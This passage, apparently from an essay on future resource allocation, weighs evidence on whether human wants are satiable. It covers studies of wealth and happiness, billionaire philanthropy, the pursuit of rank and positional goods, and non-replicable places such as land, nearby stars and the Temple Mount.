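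*Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (Diener, Horwitz and Emmons, 1985) surveyed members of the Forbes group, each worth at least $125 million. Their average satisfaction was 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, equivalent to 5.77 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is no higher than the score of people worth $1.5 to $2.9 million in the other study, although the Forbes group was more than 40 times as rich. Comparing a 1980s mail survey with one from 2012 is risky, and only half of the Forbes members who received the questionnaire replied. But taken at face value, the two samples suggest that satisfaction levels off somewhere in the millions of dollars.

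Money also left many of the Forbes group's problems unsolved. On one measure, 37% of the group were less happy than the average person in a comparison group from the same areas. One man with an enormous self-made fortune could not remember ever being happy.

### Extrapolating to a star each

Giving everyone a million watts would raise average energy use about 700-fold. The same increase would turn an income of $40,000 into $28 million a year. Diener and colleagues expected most of the Forbes group to have incomes above $10 million, so there is at least a little evidence about life at roughly that level of wealth. Giving everyone the energy output of a star would take 78 doublings from today's average, while going from an income of $15,000 to $250,000 takes only about four.

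A straight line cannot continue that far on any of these scales. A millionfold rise in income is about 20 doublings, which at 0.3 points each would take the average person in Oparina and colleagues' data from 5.5 to 11.5 on a scale that stops at 10. Eventually, either the curve must flatten or people must change what they mean by the best possible life. A flat curve near the top of a scale would therefore be weak evidence that life had stopped improving.

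What money can buy will also change. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may explain why higher incomes do little for the unhappiest people. At $100,000, those people still have unmet wants, but for things money can't yet buy. If new technology could cure depression, more resources might help them a great deal, and the plateau would move or disappear. Alternatively, a cheap treatment could make people so content that extra wealth hardly mattered to them.

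### Being happy and getting what one wants

Someone can be very happy and still want more, or have everything she asked for and be miserable. Donnelly and colleagues came close to measuring this difference between happiness and satisfied wants in a second survey, of 2,026 people worth at least $1 million. They picked out those who rated their happiness at 8 or below out of 10 and thought more money could improve it. They then asked how much more wealth would bring them to a perfect 10. The most common answer was ten times as much, the largest option. Answers did not differ significantly between wealth levels.

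Their predictions look badly wrong. People worth over $10 million averaged about 8.0 out of 10, and the less wealthy groups all averaged at least 7.7. If a person with $1 million became ten times as rich, she would probably be only slightly happier, and might then say she needed $100 million. But when Donnelly and colleagues asked what it would take to gain a single point, the most common answer, from 37%, was that no increase in wealth would change their happiness. Some of these people may have been content with what they had, while others may have thought their problems had nothing to do with money.

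Which measure matters depends on what premise 2 is for. If a person-affecting view counts only how people feel, the happiness data are the relevant ones, and they suggest that people with a minute share of the accessible resources can be about as happy as anyone is today. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) found high satisfaction even among people with very little money. But people accept or reject a bargain according to what they want. A millionaire who believes she needs ten times her wealth may hold out for it, even if it would do her no good.

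Bain and Bongiorno's lottery question is still the best available evidence on whether wants are limited. More than three quarters of the people asked chose a sum below the maximum. If the rest really do want as much as possible, giving everyone a star could satisfy most people but leave more than a billion who would prefer a larger share.

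## What very rich people do with their wealth

Bain and Bongiorno asked people to imagine having a fortune, while billionaires have real ones. Most billionaires could pay for everything they privately enjoy with a small part of their wealth, so how they use the rest is evidence about whether people's wants have a limit.

### The abundance argument

Most people care a lot about themselves and a little about strangers. The richer someone is, the less an extra dollar does for her, but a dollar she gives away can help a stranger as much as before. So if people become rich enough, we should expect even those with weak altruistic preferences to give away almost everything. Forethought considers this argument as a possible reason for optimism about how people will use cosmic resources. If the argument is right, impartialists wouldn't have to bargain for much of the surplus, because its owners would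 give it away voluntarily.

Suppose a woman divides her income between herself and others. Every doubling of her own spending helps her equally, so when she spends twice as much, her next dollar is worth half as much to her. A dollar given away is always worth the same to her, and it matches the value of another dollar for herself when she spends $10 million a year. At $100,000 a year, she values a dollar for herself 100 times as much as a dollar for others, so she gives nothing. If her income is above $10 million, she spends $10 million on herself and gives away the rest.

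The last column of the table describes someone who also gets diminishing returns from giving. Each doubling of her gifts adds the same amount of satisfaction, about a sixteenth of what she gets from doubling her own spending.

| Yearly income | Share given if a dollar given is always worth the same | Share given if giving has diminishing returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 0% | 6% |
| $10 million | 0% | 6% |
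| $100 million | 90% | 6% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 6% |
| $44 billion | 99.98% | 6% |

The bottom row is Shulman's value for the AI labour that a million watts would provide. Weaker altruism only raises the income at which the woman in the middle column starts giving. If she cared a thousand times less about others, she would start at $10 billion a year and would still give away 77% of $44 billion.

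But altruism may not be her only want with constant returns. She might also want shrines to herself, to use one of Forethought's examples. If a dollar spent on shrines is always worth twice as much to her as a dollar given away, she will spend everything above $5 million a year on shrines and give nothing at any income. In general, the surplus goes to whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns.

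### How much billionaires give

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the argument on billionaires in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The average billionaire has about $4 billion (Imberg and Shaban 2026, *Billionaire Census 2026*), which would earn $200 million a year at the same rate. With that income, the woman in the middle column would give away 95% of it.

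Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires worth a combined $20.1 trillion in March 2026, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* (2026). Imberg and Shaban of the data company Altrata count more billionaires, 3,795, but estimate that they had only $15.1 trillion in 2025.

Giving is harder to measure. Altrata's *Ultra High Net Worth Philanthropy 2024* (2024) reports that people worth at least $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, almost 38% of all giving by individuals. Billionaires accounted for 8% of individual giving, or about $40 billion. Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026) estimates that the 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, $47 billion more than a year before. That increase only roughly measures one year's giving, because the list's membership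 changes and some donors report gifts late.

| Group | Wealth | Yearly giving | Giving as a share of a 5% return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All billionaires, Forethought's figures | $16 trillion | $50 billion | 6% |
| All billionaires in 2022, Altrata's figures | $11.1 trillion | $40 billion | 7% |
| 400 richest Americans, 2025 to 2026 | $6.7 trillion at the start | $47 billion | 14% |

The 400 Americans alone nearly match Forethought's figure of $50 billion for the whole world, so that figure is probably too low now. But a 5% return on $20.1 trillion is about $1 trillion, and even $100 billion would be only 10% of that.

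Billionaires have also been earning much more than 5%. The 400 Americans' wealth rose by $1.4 trillion in a year, or 21%, so their gifts came to about 3% of what they gained. Much of that gain is in share prices, which could fall. Americans as a whole gave $394 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 1.5% of their personal income, which was roughly $26 trillion. The richest Americans therefore seem to give a larger share of what they gain than Americans as a whole do, but nothing close to 90%.

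Among the rich, the share of wealth given away doesn't seem to rise with wealth. Billionaires gave about 21% of the $190 billion in donations that Altrata counted, although they held 23 to 25% of the group's wealth. They therefore gave a slightly smaller fraction of their fortunes than people with between $30 million and $1 billion. Lifetime gifts by the Forbes 400 have also fallen from 5% of their wealth in 2024 to 4.4% in 2026, and more than 40% of them have given less than 1%. Part of the fall may reflect a delay in when gifts are counted, because Forbes excludes money still in donors' foundations.

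A few billionaires do behave as the abundance argument predicts. The investor George Soros has given away 74% of his wealth, by Forbes's estimate. MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares when she divorced Jeff Bezos, has since given away 46% of her wealth, an average of more than $5 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). Lake (2026) reports that she still has nearly $35 billion because the shares rose so much.

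Others may intend to give later. The Giving Pledge is a promise to give away most of one's wealth, in life or by will. Only nine of its 256 signatories have done so in 15 years, according to Fortune (2025), and the original 57 American signatories have become 166% richer after inflation. An altruist who expects high returns can reasonably wait. But the bank UBS expects billionaires to pass on $6.9 trillion by 2040, at least $5.9 trillion of it to their children, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Global Wealth Creation Examined in UBS Billionaires Report*.

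### Why the rich keep saving

Billionaires don't spend most of their money on themselves. Stakes in companies make up 73% of the average billionaire's portfolio. According to Imberg and Shaban, property and luxury assets make up 1.7% of the average billionaire's wealth, or about $68 million out of $4 billion. About 15% of billionaires own all or part of a private jet, and 5% own a yacht.

Billionaires' luxury collections are still growing, so they may not yet have all the luxuries they want. The average billionaire's holdings of art, sports teams, jewellery, jets and similar assets grew by 13.3% a year over the past decade, while the average fortune grew by only about 3% a year. Rising prices must explain some of the difference, and billionaires buy many of these things partly as investments.

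Saving for old age can't explain billionaires' fortunes. The average billionaire is 71. To use up $4 billion over 20 years while earning 5% annually, someone that age would have to spend about $320 million a year, or nearly $900,000 a day.

In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, the economist Christopher Carroll (2000) argued that the richest households save more than they would if they only wanted to pay for their own or their heirs' future consumption. He concluded that the simplest model that fits their behaviour is one in which people want wealth for its own sake, or for benefits it brings while they hold it, such as power and social status. In his model, the returns to holding wealth diminish more slowly than the returns to consumption, so people keep a larger share of their resources as they get richer.

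Carroll's model has the same structure as the abundance argument, with wealth in place of altruism. If he is right, premise 2 may fail for some people, because they may have a satiable desire for consumption but an insatiable desire for wealth. A star might not satisfy someone who values wealth for rank or protection if everyone else has a star too.

### Ambitions in space

Some billionaires have projects that could use up almost any fortune. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, said at a space conference in 2016 that he was accumulating assets only to help make life multiplanetary. He hoped to cut the price of moving to Mars to about $200,000 per person, and thought a self-sustaining city would need about a million people. Their fares would come to $200 billion, and building the city would cost more. Forbes estimated his fortune at $839 billion in March 2026, over four times the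 total for fares.

Jeff Bezos told the publisher Mathias Döpfner in 2018 that space travel was the only way he could see to use so much money. He was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund his rocket company, Blue Origin. In 2019 he described a future with a trillion people in the Solar System, who would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins.

Companies also want to put computers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. It called them a first step towards a civilisation that can use the full power of the Sun. Google plans to test its AI chips on two satellites by early 2027.

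None of this is consumption in the usual sense. Orbital data centres are mainly business investments, and a company might build them whatever its owners ultimately want. Musk and Bezos describe their other plans as altruistic, Musk's as a way to protect humanity from extinction and Bezos's as a way to give it room to grow. If they are sincere, figures for charitable donations leave out most of what they regard as their giving. Forbes estimates that Musk has given 0.06% of his fortune to charity, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*.

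But Musk has also said he wants power over what he builds. On a Tesla investor call in October 2025, he said he would be uncomfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. That needn't be selfish, since he may think he would use that influence more safely than others would.

One way to tell rivalry from altruism is to ask how the owner would feel if somebody else finished the project first. Someone who only wanted humanity to settle space would be delighted. When NASA chose SpaceX alone to build a Moon lander in 2021, Blue Origin sued. This looks like rivalry, though Blue Origin may simply have wanted the revenue, or Bezos may have thought two landers would be safer than one.

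Whatever the motives, these ambitions are small by cosmic standards. At a million watts per person, Bezos's trillion people would use about one part in 380 million of the Sun's output. If each of the 8.3 billion people alive founded a civilisation of that size, together they would need the output of about 22 Suns, and at least 10^18 stars are reachable. Even someone who wanted the Sun's full output could get it from a single star of her own that was as bright as the Sun. So these billionaires' stated goals are satiable. They would count against premise 2 only if reaching them led the billionaires to adopt much larger ones.

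### How typical billionaires are

Billionaires may be unusually hard to satisfy. About 62% of them made their own fortunes, and someone content with $10 million would often have stopped working long before making a billion. If ambition explained the low rate of giving, heirs should be more generous than founders, but Altrata found no clear connection between the source of rich people's wealth and their generosity.

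Very rich people hold most of their wealth in companies they control. A founder who gives away shares may lose control of her firm, and she may believe that running it does more good than any charity could. Among Altrata's donors worth at least $30 million, the most generous fifth held 46% of their wealth in cash and other assets that are easy to sell, compared with 26% for the average billionaire. This may be because cash is easier to give away than a company, but people who plan to give may also sell their companies first.

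Billionaires, like the winners of Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lotteries, can buy only what exists today. Forethought expects technology to create more ways for people to spend money on themselves. If so, current spending on luxuries is a poor guide to future spending. Altruists may also be limited today, because finding good uses for billions of dollars takes staff and time. Musk calls philanthropy "very hard", according to Fortune. A total utilitarian with spare galaxies wouldn't have that problem, so some people who give little now might give much more in the future.

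### One insatiable person in a thousand

If only one person in 1,000 has selfish wants that no share could satisfy, how much this matters depends on who owns the resources.

If everyone alive owned an equal part of the accessible resources, the insatiable people would keep 0.1% of the total. The others could give up everything beyond one star each, leaving almost 99.9% for other uses. If everyone instead received only one star, about 8 million people would be dissatisfied, but they would take no more than anyone else.

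The share that insatiable people keep depends heavily on whether ownership follows present wealth. Imberg and Shaban estimate that about 5.9 million people are worth more than $5 million. Only one in 1,550 of them is a billionaire, but billionaires hold 13% of the group's wealth. If this group divided the cosmos in proportion to wealth and only the billionaires were insatiable, they would keep 13% of it, 200 times what they would keep under an equal division.

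Wealth is also becoming more concentrated among billionaires. In 2017, ten people had more than $50 billion each, and together they held 7% of all billionaire wealth. By 2025 there were 29 such people, and they held 27%. If the owners of a few AI and rocket companies end up controlling most of the accessible resources, one owner with insatiable wants could have more influence over how those resources are used than billions of people whose wants are satiable.

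Equal shares might not stay equal. Forethought points out that patient people tend to save more and so come to own more. Suppose people can sell their shares, and the one person in 1,000 who is insatiable reinvests so much that their holdings grow 2% a year faster than everyone else's. Together, these people would go from owning 0.1% of the total to owning half of it in about 350 years. Patient altruists could gain in the same way, so the outcome would also depend on how many there were at the start and how much they saved.

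## Experiments on rank and relative position

Some billionaires may keep accumulating wealth because they want to be richer than other billionaires. Growth can't put everyone on top, so positional goods are a problem for premise 2 no matter how large the accessible resources are.

### Absolute and relative needs

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever others have, but they feel relative needs only if meeting those needs lifts them above other people. Keynes thought growth might soon meet absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level of wealth.

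In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and suggested that people might then work fifteen hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown by roughly that much, but most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice that long. Relative needs, such as the desire to be better off than others, could explain this. So could absolute needs that money couldn't meet in 1930, such as the need for medical treatments that didn't exist yet.

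Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Education can work this way. If employers hire the best-qualified applicants, a degree helps an applicant only while others lack one. Once most applicants have degrees, employers can require a higher qualification, and everyone has to study longer to compete for the same jobs.

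The economist Robert Frank compares positional spending to an arms race. In one of his examples, large antlers help a bull elk win fights over mates but make it harder for him to escape wolves in the woods. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and all would be safer.

The same could be true of rivals in space. Forethought imagines people who want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. Suppose one person fills 60 galaxies with art and a rival fills 50. Neither will ever have enough, because each can use another galaxy to get ahead or stay ahead. But if both gave up nine tenths of their galaxies, they would have 6 and 5, the same person would be ahead, and 99 galaxies would be free for other uses. So rivals can have insatiable wants and still use few resources, provided they all cut back together.

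### Choosing between income and rank

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better*, asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others.

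People cared most about relative position in choices about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least in choices about holiday time. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that one would expect people to judge visible things like cars, but not clothespins, by comparison. Surveys by Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and colleagues in Costa Rica and Sweden also found that relative position matters more for cars than for holidays or leisure.

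Many of these studies used small or unrepresentative samples. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany and let them answer that they had no preference. For income, they were asked to choose between getting €3,000 a month while others got €2,000, and getting €4,000 while others got €6,000. The table gives the share who chose the option where they had less but were ahead of others.

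| Item | Chose to be ahead of others |
| --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 32.8% |
| Leisure | 25.3% |
| Debt | 16.4% |

A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose being ahead of others than chose the larger absolute amount. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose being ahead on every item except debt. This supports the view that the answers reflect a concern with rank, although the link for leisure was no longer significant after controls for other attitudes.

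The answers set only a minimum on how much people value rank. The Germans who chose the lower income gave up less than half a doubling of income, and those at Harvard gave up one doubling, but either group might have given up much more. If every doubling helps someone equally and rank is worth only one doubling to her, she will hardly care about rank compared with the 78 doublings that a star would provide. But if her consumption is satiable, another doubling becomes almost worthless once she is rich, and rank may be the main thing she still wants. Stronger evidence that private consumption is satiable therefore makes the argument depend more on what happens to rank.

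Behringer and colleagues found that people who were more satisfied with their income were more likely to choose the higher rank over the larger income, though the link was statistically significant only when they controlled for several other attitudes at once. They suggest that people who feel short of money choose the larger income because they need it. If so, surveys of people on today's incomes understate how much a very rich population would care about rank.

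One laboratory experiment provides contrary evidence. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), people earned money from a task and could spend it on digital "decals", which had no material value but were visible to other members of their group. Spending on decals was largely independent of earnings. If that pattern held at much higher incomes, positional spending would become a negligible part of people's budgets. However, the differences in earnings within a laboratory are tiny compared with the difference between earning a salary and owning a star.

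### Neighbours, colleagues and lottery winners

In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer matched survey answers from Americans to average earnings in their local areas. People with the same income were less happy where their neighbours earned more. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. The effect was strongest for people who socialised with their neighbours.

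Neighbours' incomes can affect well-being for reasons other than envy. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists several, including better public services, higher living costs and changed expectations of one's own future income. In American Gallup data, it found that higher incomes within a person's own postal district went with greater well-being, while higher incomes across the wider metropolitan area went with lower well-being. High rents could explain part of the second result, and they would matter much less to somebody with the resources of a star.

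An experiment on pay avoids some of these problems. In 2008 a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of University of California employees about the website and surveyed all employees a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the analysis covers 6,411 people.

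Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about 20%. Most of this effect came from the lowest-paid quarter. Since many recipients never looked at the site, the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large. Employees above the median became no more satisfied. Rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

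The badly paid employees reacted to learning that colleagues earned more as if it were bad news, even though it might have meant that a raise was coming. Their reaction supports the explanation based on relative position.

Norwegian tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which created a similar but unintended test across a whole country. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. He attributes some of this, though probably not all, to people changing their views of their own relative income. The wider gap doesn't show whether poorer people lost more than richer people gained, so it is little evidence about the effect on total well-being.

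The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides the best evidence against strong rivalry. Each week the lottery picks a postcode, averaging 19 households, and gives cash and a new BMW to the residents who bought tickets. For about a third of households in a typical winning postcode, the prize is worth about eight months' income. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, found that neighbours who won nothing spent more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, but were no less happy six months later. A later version, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), still found the effect on cars among people who lived next door to winners and hadn't played.

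Neighbours therefore seem to compete over visible goods even when losing doesn't make them unhappy. But the survey may have missed small changes in happiness, since winning didn't make the Dutch households happier either, while it did make the Swedish winners in Lindqvist and colleagues' study happier. People may also mind a neighbour's luck less than a colleague's higher salary, because a lottery win doesn't imply that the neighbour is better at anything and the money soon runs out.

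### Equal, unequal and growing shares

*Allocating Positional Goods* (2024) defines a person's status as the fraction of people who have less than she does, plus half the fraction who have the same. If everyone takes part, average status is always one half, because when one person moves up, the people she passes lose as much status in total as she gains.

Suppose there are three people, and each one's utility is the sum of two terms:

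U = (1 − 1/c) + s

Here c is her consumption and s is her status relative to the other two, which is 0 at the bottom, 1 at the top and 1/2 if all three are equal. Each term can contribute at most 1. The last column of the table assumes that being below the middle hurts and being above it adds nothing, as Card and colleagues' results suggest.

| Consumption | Utility of each person | Total | Total if high rank adds nothing |
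| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 0.80, 1.40, 1.93 | 4.13 | 3.63 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1.50, 1.50, 1.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 | 1.00, 1.50, 2.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

A hundredfold increase in everyone's consumption raises the total by only about 0.3 to 0.4, and no further growth can raise it above 4.5. The poorest person in the last row consumes 50 times as much as anyone in the first row and is still worse off. Inequality hardly affects the first measure of the total once everyone is rich, because one person's high rank offsets another's low rank. If high rank adds nothing, equality raises the total by half a point however rich everyone becomes.

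With equal shares, each person can get at most 1.5 of the 2 points she would have if she were rich and on top. That makes her at most 75% satisfied, less than the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom suggested for policy C. A larger human share wouldn't help, because everyone's rank would stay the same if humans took the other 99.99% of the cosmos and divided it equally. A fair lottery for first place wouldn't help either, because the average rank would still be one half. Concern with rank among existing people is therefore a reason to want equal shares, but not more galaxies.

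### Whom people compare themselves with

That conclusion depends on people comparing themselves only with each other. Under policy C, somebody else owns or uses 99.99% of the resources.

If people mind how many others are richer, the number of owners matters. One enormously rich owner would hardly change the rank of 8.3 billion people. But 830 billion digital minds, each richer than any human, would lower the average human's status from 0.5 to about 0.005. If instead 83 trillion minds equally shared the 99.99% that humans don't own, each would have about as much as one human, and the average human's status would stay at 0.5.

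If people instead compare themselves with whoever has the most, a single owner is the worst case. To match someone who controlled 99.99% of the cosmos, a person would need about half of it, and only one other person could have that much. That person's demand for resources would be limited only by the largest holder's share. Relative wealth can also matter for safety, if a rival can turn it into weapons, but the concern here is only rank.

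Most of the evidence suggests that people compare themselves with those close to them. Among employees at the Los Angeles campus who used the salary website because of Card and colleagues' email, 87% looked up people in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up well-known employees. Econlife's *November 1 has been called Finland’s “National Jealousy Day”* reports that 61% of people in one Norwegian survey said they had searched for close relatives, and that many were less curious about colleagues. Professors seem to compare themselves with a wider group than other staff do. Professors paid less than the median for their whole campus became less satisfied when they learned about salaries, while those paid more became more satisfied.

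In *Distributional Preferences in Larger Groups*, Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli had people choose between income distributions for societies of seven or more. Participants tended to choose distributions that lowered the income of the person directly above them, which fits the idea that comparisons are local. But they also tended to lower the income of the richest person, while caring little about others with high incomes. If people react the same way to the owner of a billion galaxies, they will resent that owner even at a great distance.

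Nobody has tested whether people would treat digital minds as rivals. Chess programs have been able to beat every human player for years, and people still compete for the human title, so an AI's superiority doesn't always make human rank worthless. But people might feel differently about digital minds that own things and ask for respect, which chess programs don't do.

Children born later would enter the ranking too. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which eight billion people from before the transition have had a thousand years to invest and are like gods to the 92 billion born afterwards. If everyone within each group were equal, the older people's status would average 0.96 and the newcomers' 0.46. That would suit existing people who care about rank, but an impartialist would give the newcomers' disappointment equal weight.

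### Ways to reduce the conflict

The zero-sum result applies to a single ranking that everyone cares about equally, but people can compete in many separate contests. If one of two friends cares only about chess and the other only about gardening, each can be first at what she cares about. Eight billion people could form enough clubs, congregations and games for nearly everyone to excel somewhere. Astral Codex Ten suggests that physical distance would also help, since the very rich might live on one world while people with equal incomes lived on others and never met the very rich.

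But people also rank the contests. Someone who wins a village chess tournament may still wish she were a famous scientist. The essay that Astral Codex Ten is answering, from the blog No Set Gauge, warns that only local games would be left. AIs would be better poets, artists and philosophers, so nobody would care what a human achieved unless they knew that human personally. Someone with larger ambitions might find a wide choice of small contests poor compensation.

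Frank's remedy is a steep tax on consumption. If everyone who builds a mansion has to pay it, they can all build smaller ones without losing rank. The same tax could apply to galaxies used for display. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias objects that people might compete in ways the tax doesn't cover, such as lifting weights or spending more time waxing their cars. That would still be an improvement from an impartialist's point of view, because muscles use far fewer resources than galaxies. A harder problem is that one authority would have to tax all the rivals. If only some of them had to pay, they would fall behind and have a reason to leave that authority's territory.

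A government could also make differences harder to see. The American Economic Association reports that Norway kept its tax records public but in 2014 began letting people see who had looked up their records, which might discourage snooping on friends. Private ownership of a galaxy would probably be harder to hide than income.

Virtual worlds could offer rank without anyone losing it. Astral Codex Ten mentions a simulation in which each user is the richest person around. In *Allocating Positional Goods*, people who stay out of the contest have no status and raise the status of everyone who takes part. With 99 non-competing characters for each competing human, the humans' average status would be 0.995, even if they all had equal wealth.

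This would satisfy only people who don't mind that the admiration is artificial. Someone who wants to outrank her brother won't be content to outrank a character designed to lose. If the characters are convincing because they have real feelings, they may be digital minds that matter morally. Creating a permanent underclass of them to flatter humans would then be hard to justify. Characters without feelings avoid that problem but may be less satisfying to defeat.

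The remaining option is to change the desire. Keynes expected a change in moral attitudes to do this. He thought that once accumulating wealth no longer served a social purpose, people would see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity" and stop applauding those who pursued it. He conceded that many people would go on chasing wealth unless they found a substitute. Disapproval could also lead people to compete over something else, such as being admired for their modesty.

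Technology might let people remove the wish for superiority directly. Someone who finds her envy painful might be glad to lose it. But a person who enjoys winning has little reason to give up the wish, and may regard ambition as part of who she is. If only the envious gave it up, the people still competing would be those who most wanted to win.

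## Places that cannot be copied

Earth, Jerusalem, the Grand Canyon and the nearest stars are non-replicable goods. People who want rank can sometimes invent a new contest to win, but no one can make a second copy of a particular place. Premise 3, that existing people need only a minute fraction of the accessible resources, could therefore be true of energy while many people still lack the places they want most.

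### Land and nearby stars

Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including ice and desert. An equal split among 8.3 billion people would give each person 1.8 hectares, or about two and a half football pitches. Moving farms and factories into space would free more of this land for homes and wilderness, but the total would stay the same.

Nearby stars are much scarcer. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (Golovin, Reffert and colleagues, 2022) lists 5,230 stars within 82 light years. At that density there are about 9,600 within 100 light years, or one for every 860,000 people. About 72% of them are red dwarfs, which are far dimmer than the Sun. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (Kirkpatrick, Marocco and colleagues, 2023) counts about 3,600 objects within 65 light years. A fifth of those are brown dwarfs, which are too light to sustain hydrogen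 fusion, and the rest imply a slightly higher total of about 10,400 stars within 100 light years. Even within 326 light years, *Gaia Early Data Release 3* (2020) catalogues 331,312 objects, or only one for every 25,000 people.

The nearest 8.3 billion stars, one for everyone alive, extend to very roughly 20,000 light years from the Sun. This estimate allows for the thinness of the Milky Way's disc and the crowding of stars towards its centre. If stars were as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, a sphere with a radius of 9,500 light years would contain enough. On the figures in *The structure of the Milky Way based on unWISE 3.4μm integrated photometry* (2021), the density of stars in the main disc falls by almost two thirds for every 800 light years above or below its middle plane. Beyond a thousand light years or so, most of the additional stars are therefore to the sides. For the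 distance to the centre of the galaxy, *The Galaxy in Context* (Bland-Hawthorn and Gerhard, 2016) uses about 27,000 light years. As a check, the map *The Universe within 5000 Light Years* gives 300 million stars for its region. Scaling that up by the area of the disc, and ignoring the crowding towards the centre, gives about 26,000 light years.

At a tenth of light speed, it takes about 40 years to reach the closest star and 200,000 years to reach the furthest of these. Someone living at the furthest one who sent a message at light speed to a friend on Earth would wait 40,000 years for a reply.

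There aren't enough nearby stars for everyone to own one, but people could share them. If everyone stayed within 100 light years, each star would have to support 860,000 people. Even a star with 1% of the Sun's output would give each of them over 4 × 10^18 watts, about 200,000 times as much as all of humanity uses now.

### Land prices and growth

The history of land prices gives some idea of what happens to such goods as people get richer. Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, the average price rose 3.3-fold between 1950 and 2012. To find out why, they treated a house as a combination of land and a building. If land makes up half of a house's value, then

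growth in house prices = (growth in land prices)^0.5 × (growth in building costs)^0.5

Building costs rose only 1.5-fold, so land prices must have risen about 7.5-fold. By this calculation, land accounts for 84% of the rise in house prices. The figure is 76% if land makes up a quarter of a house's value and 92% if it makes up three quarters. Direct records of residential land prices are rare, but they closely matched the calculated prices in the four countries where Knoll and colleagues could compare them.

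This fits the economist David Ricardo's 1817 argument that growth mainly benefits landowners, because they own something whose supply is fixed. If everyone spent a constant share of their income on land, a 700-fold rise in incomes would raise land prices 700-fold, and nobody would have more land.

House prices stayed roughly constant from the 1870s to the middle of the twentieth century, although incomes and populations grew. Residential land prices fell between the world wars and did not return to their pre-1913 level until the 1970s. One possible reason is that railways and cars let people live further from work, which made more land useful. Planning rules may explain some of the later rise, since they limit what people can build. New technology could make remote parts of Earth more attractive again, but only until people have made good use of all of them.

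The premium for an original can be even larger in art. The painting *Salvator Mundi* sold for £45 in 1958, when the seller did not think it was by Leonardo da Vinci. After several experts attributed it to him, a buyer paid $450 million for it in 2017. An excellent copy would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The sale shows how much a very rich person may pay for an original, though one sale is not evidence of a general trend.

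People who compete for rank might also prefer scarce places to galaxies. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about a future in which ordinary wants get the resources near Earth and more unusual ones get the rest of the cosmos, points out that people today show off wealth through the price of their possessions, not their total mass. If the essay is right, rivals might leave distant galaxies alone and bid for land on Earth. Impartialists would gain, but people who just wanted to stay in their home town would face higher prices.

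### Sacred sites

Land usually has a price, but the Temple Mount in Jerusalem is sacred to two religions. It is the holiest site in Judaism, because two ancient temples stood there, and one of the holiest in Islam, because it contains the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock. In the discussion of *Stratified Utopia*, its author concedes that some people would mourn if the temple were never rebuilt, while others would mourn if Al-Aqsa were destroyed to make room for it. This is a difficulty for the essay, which favours a future in which nobody has to mourn the loss of anything.

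Two satiable wants can be incompatible. Each side's want is satiable, because the whole compound covers only about 14 hectares, but both sides want the same land, and more galaxies would not change that.

Some of the people involved could still get what they want. Many Orthodox Jews believe that rebuilding the Temple must wait for the Messiah, so they can hope for it without asking anyone to demolish a mosque now. Someone who wants to build it herself, in her lifetime, can't be satisfied this way.

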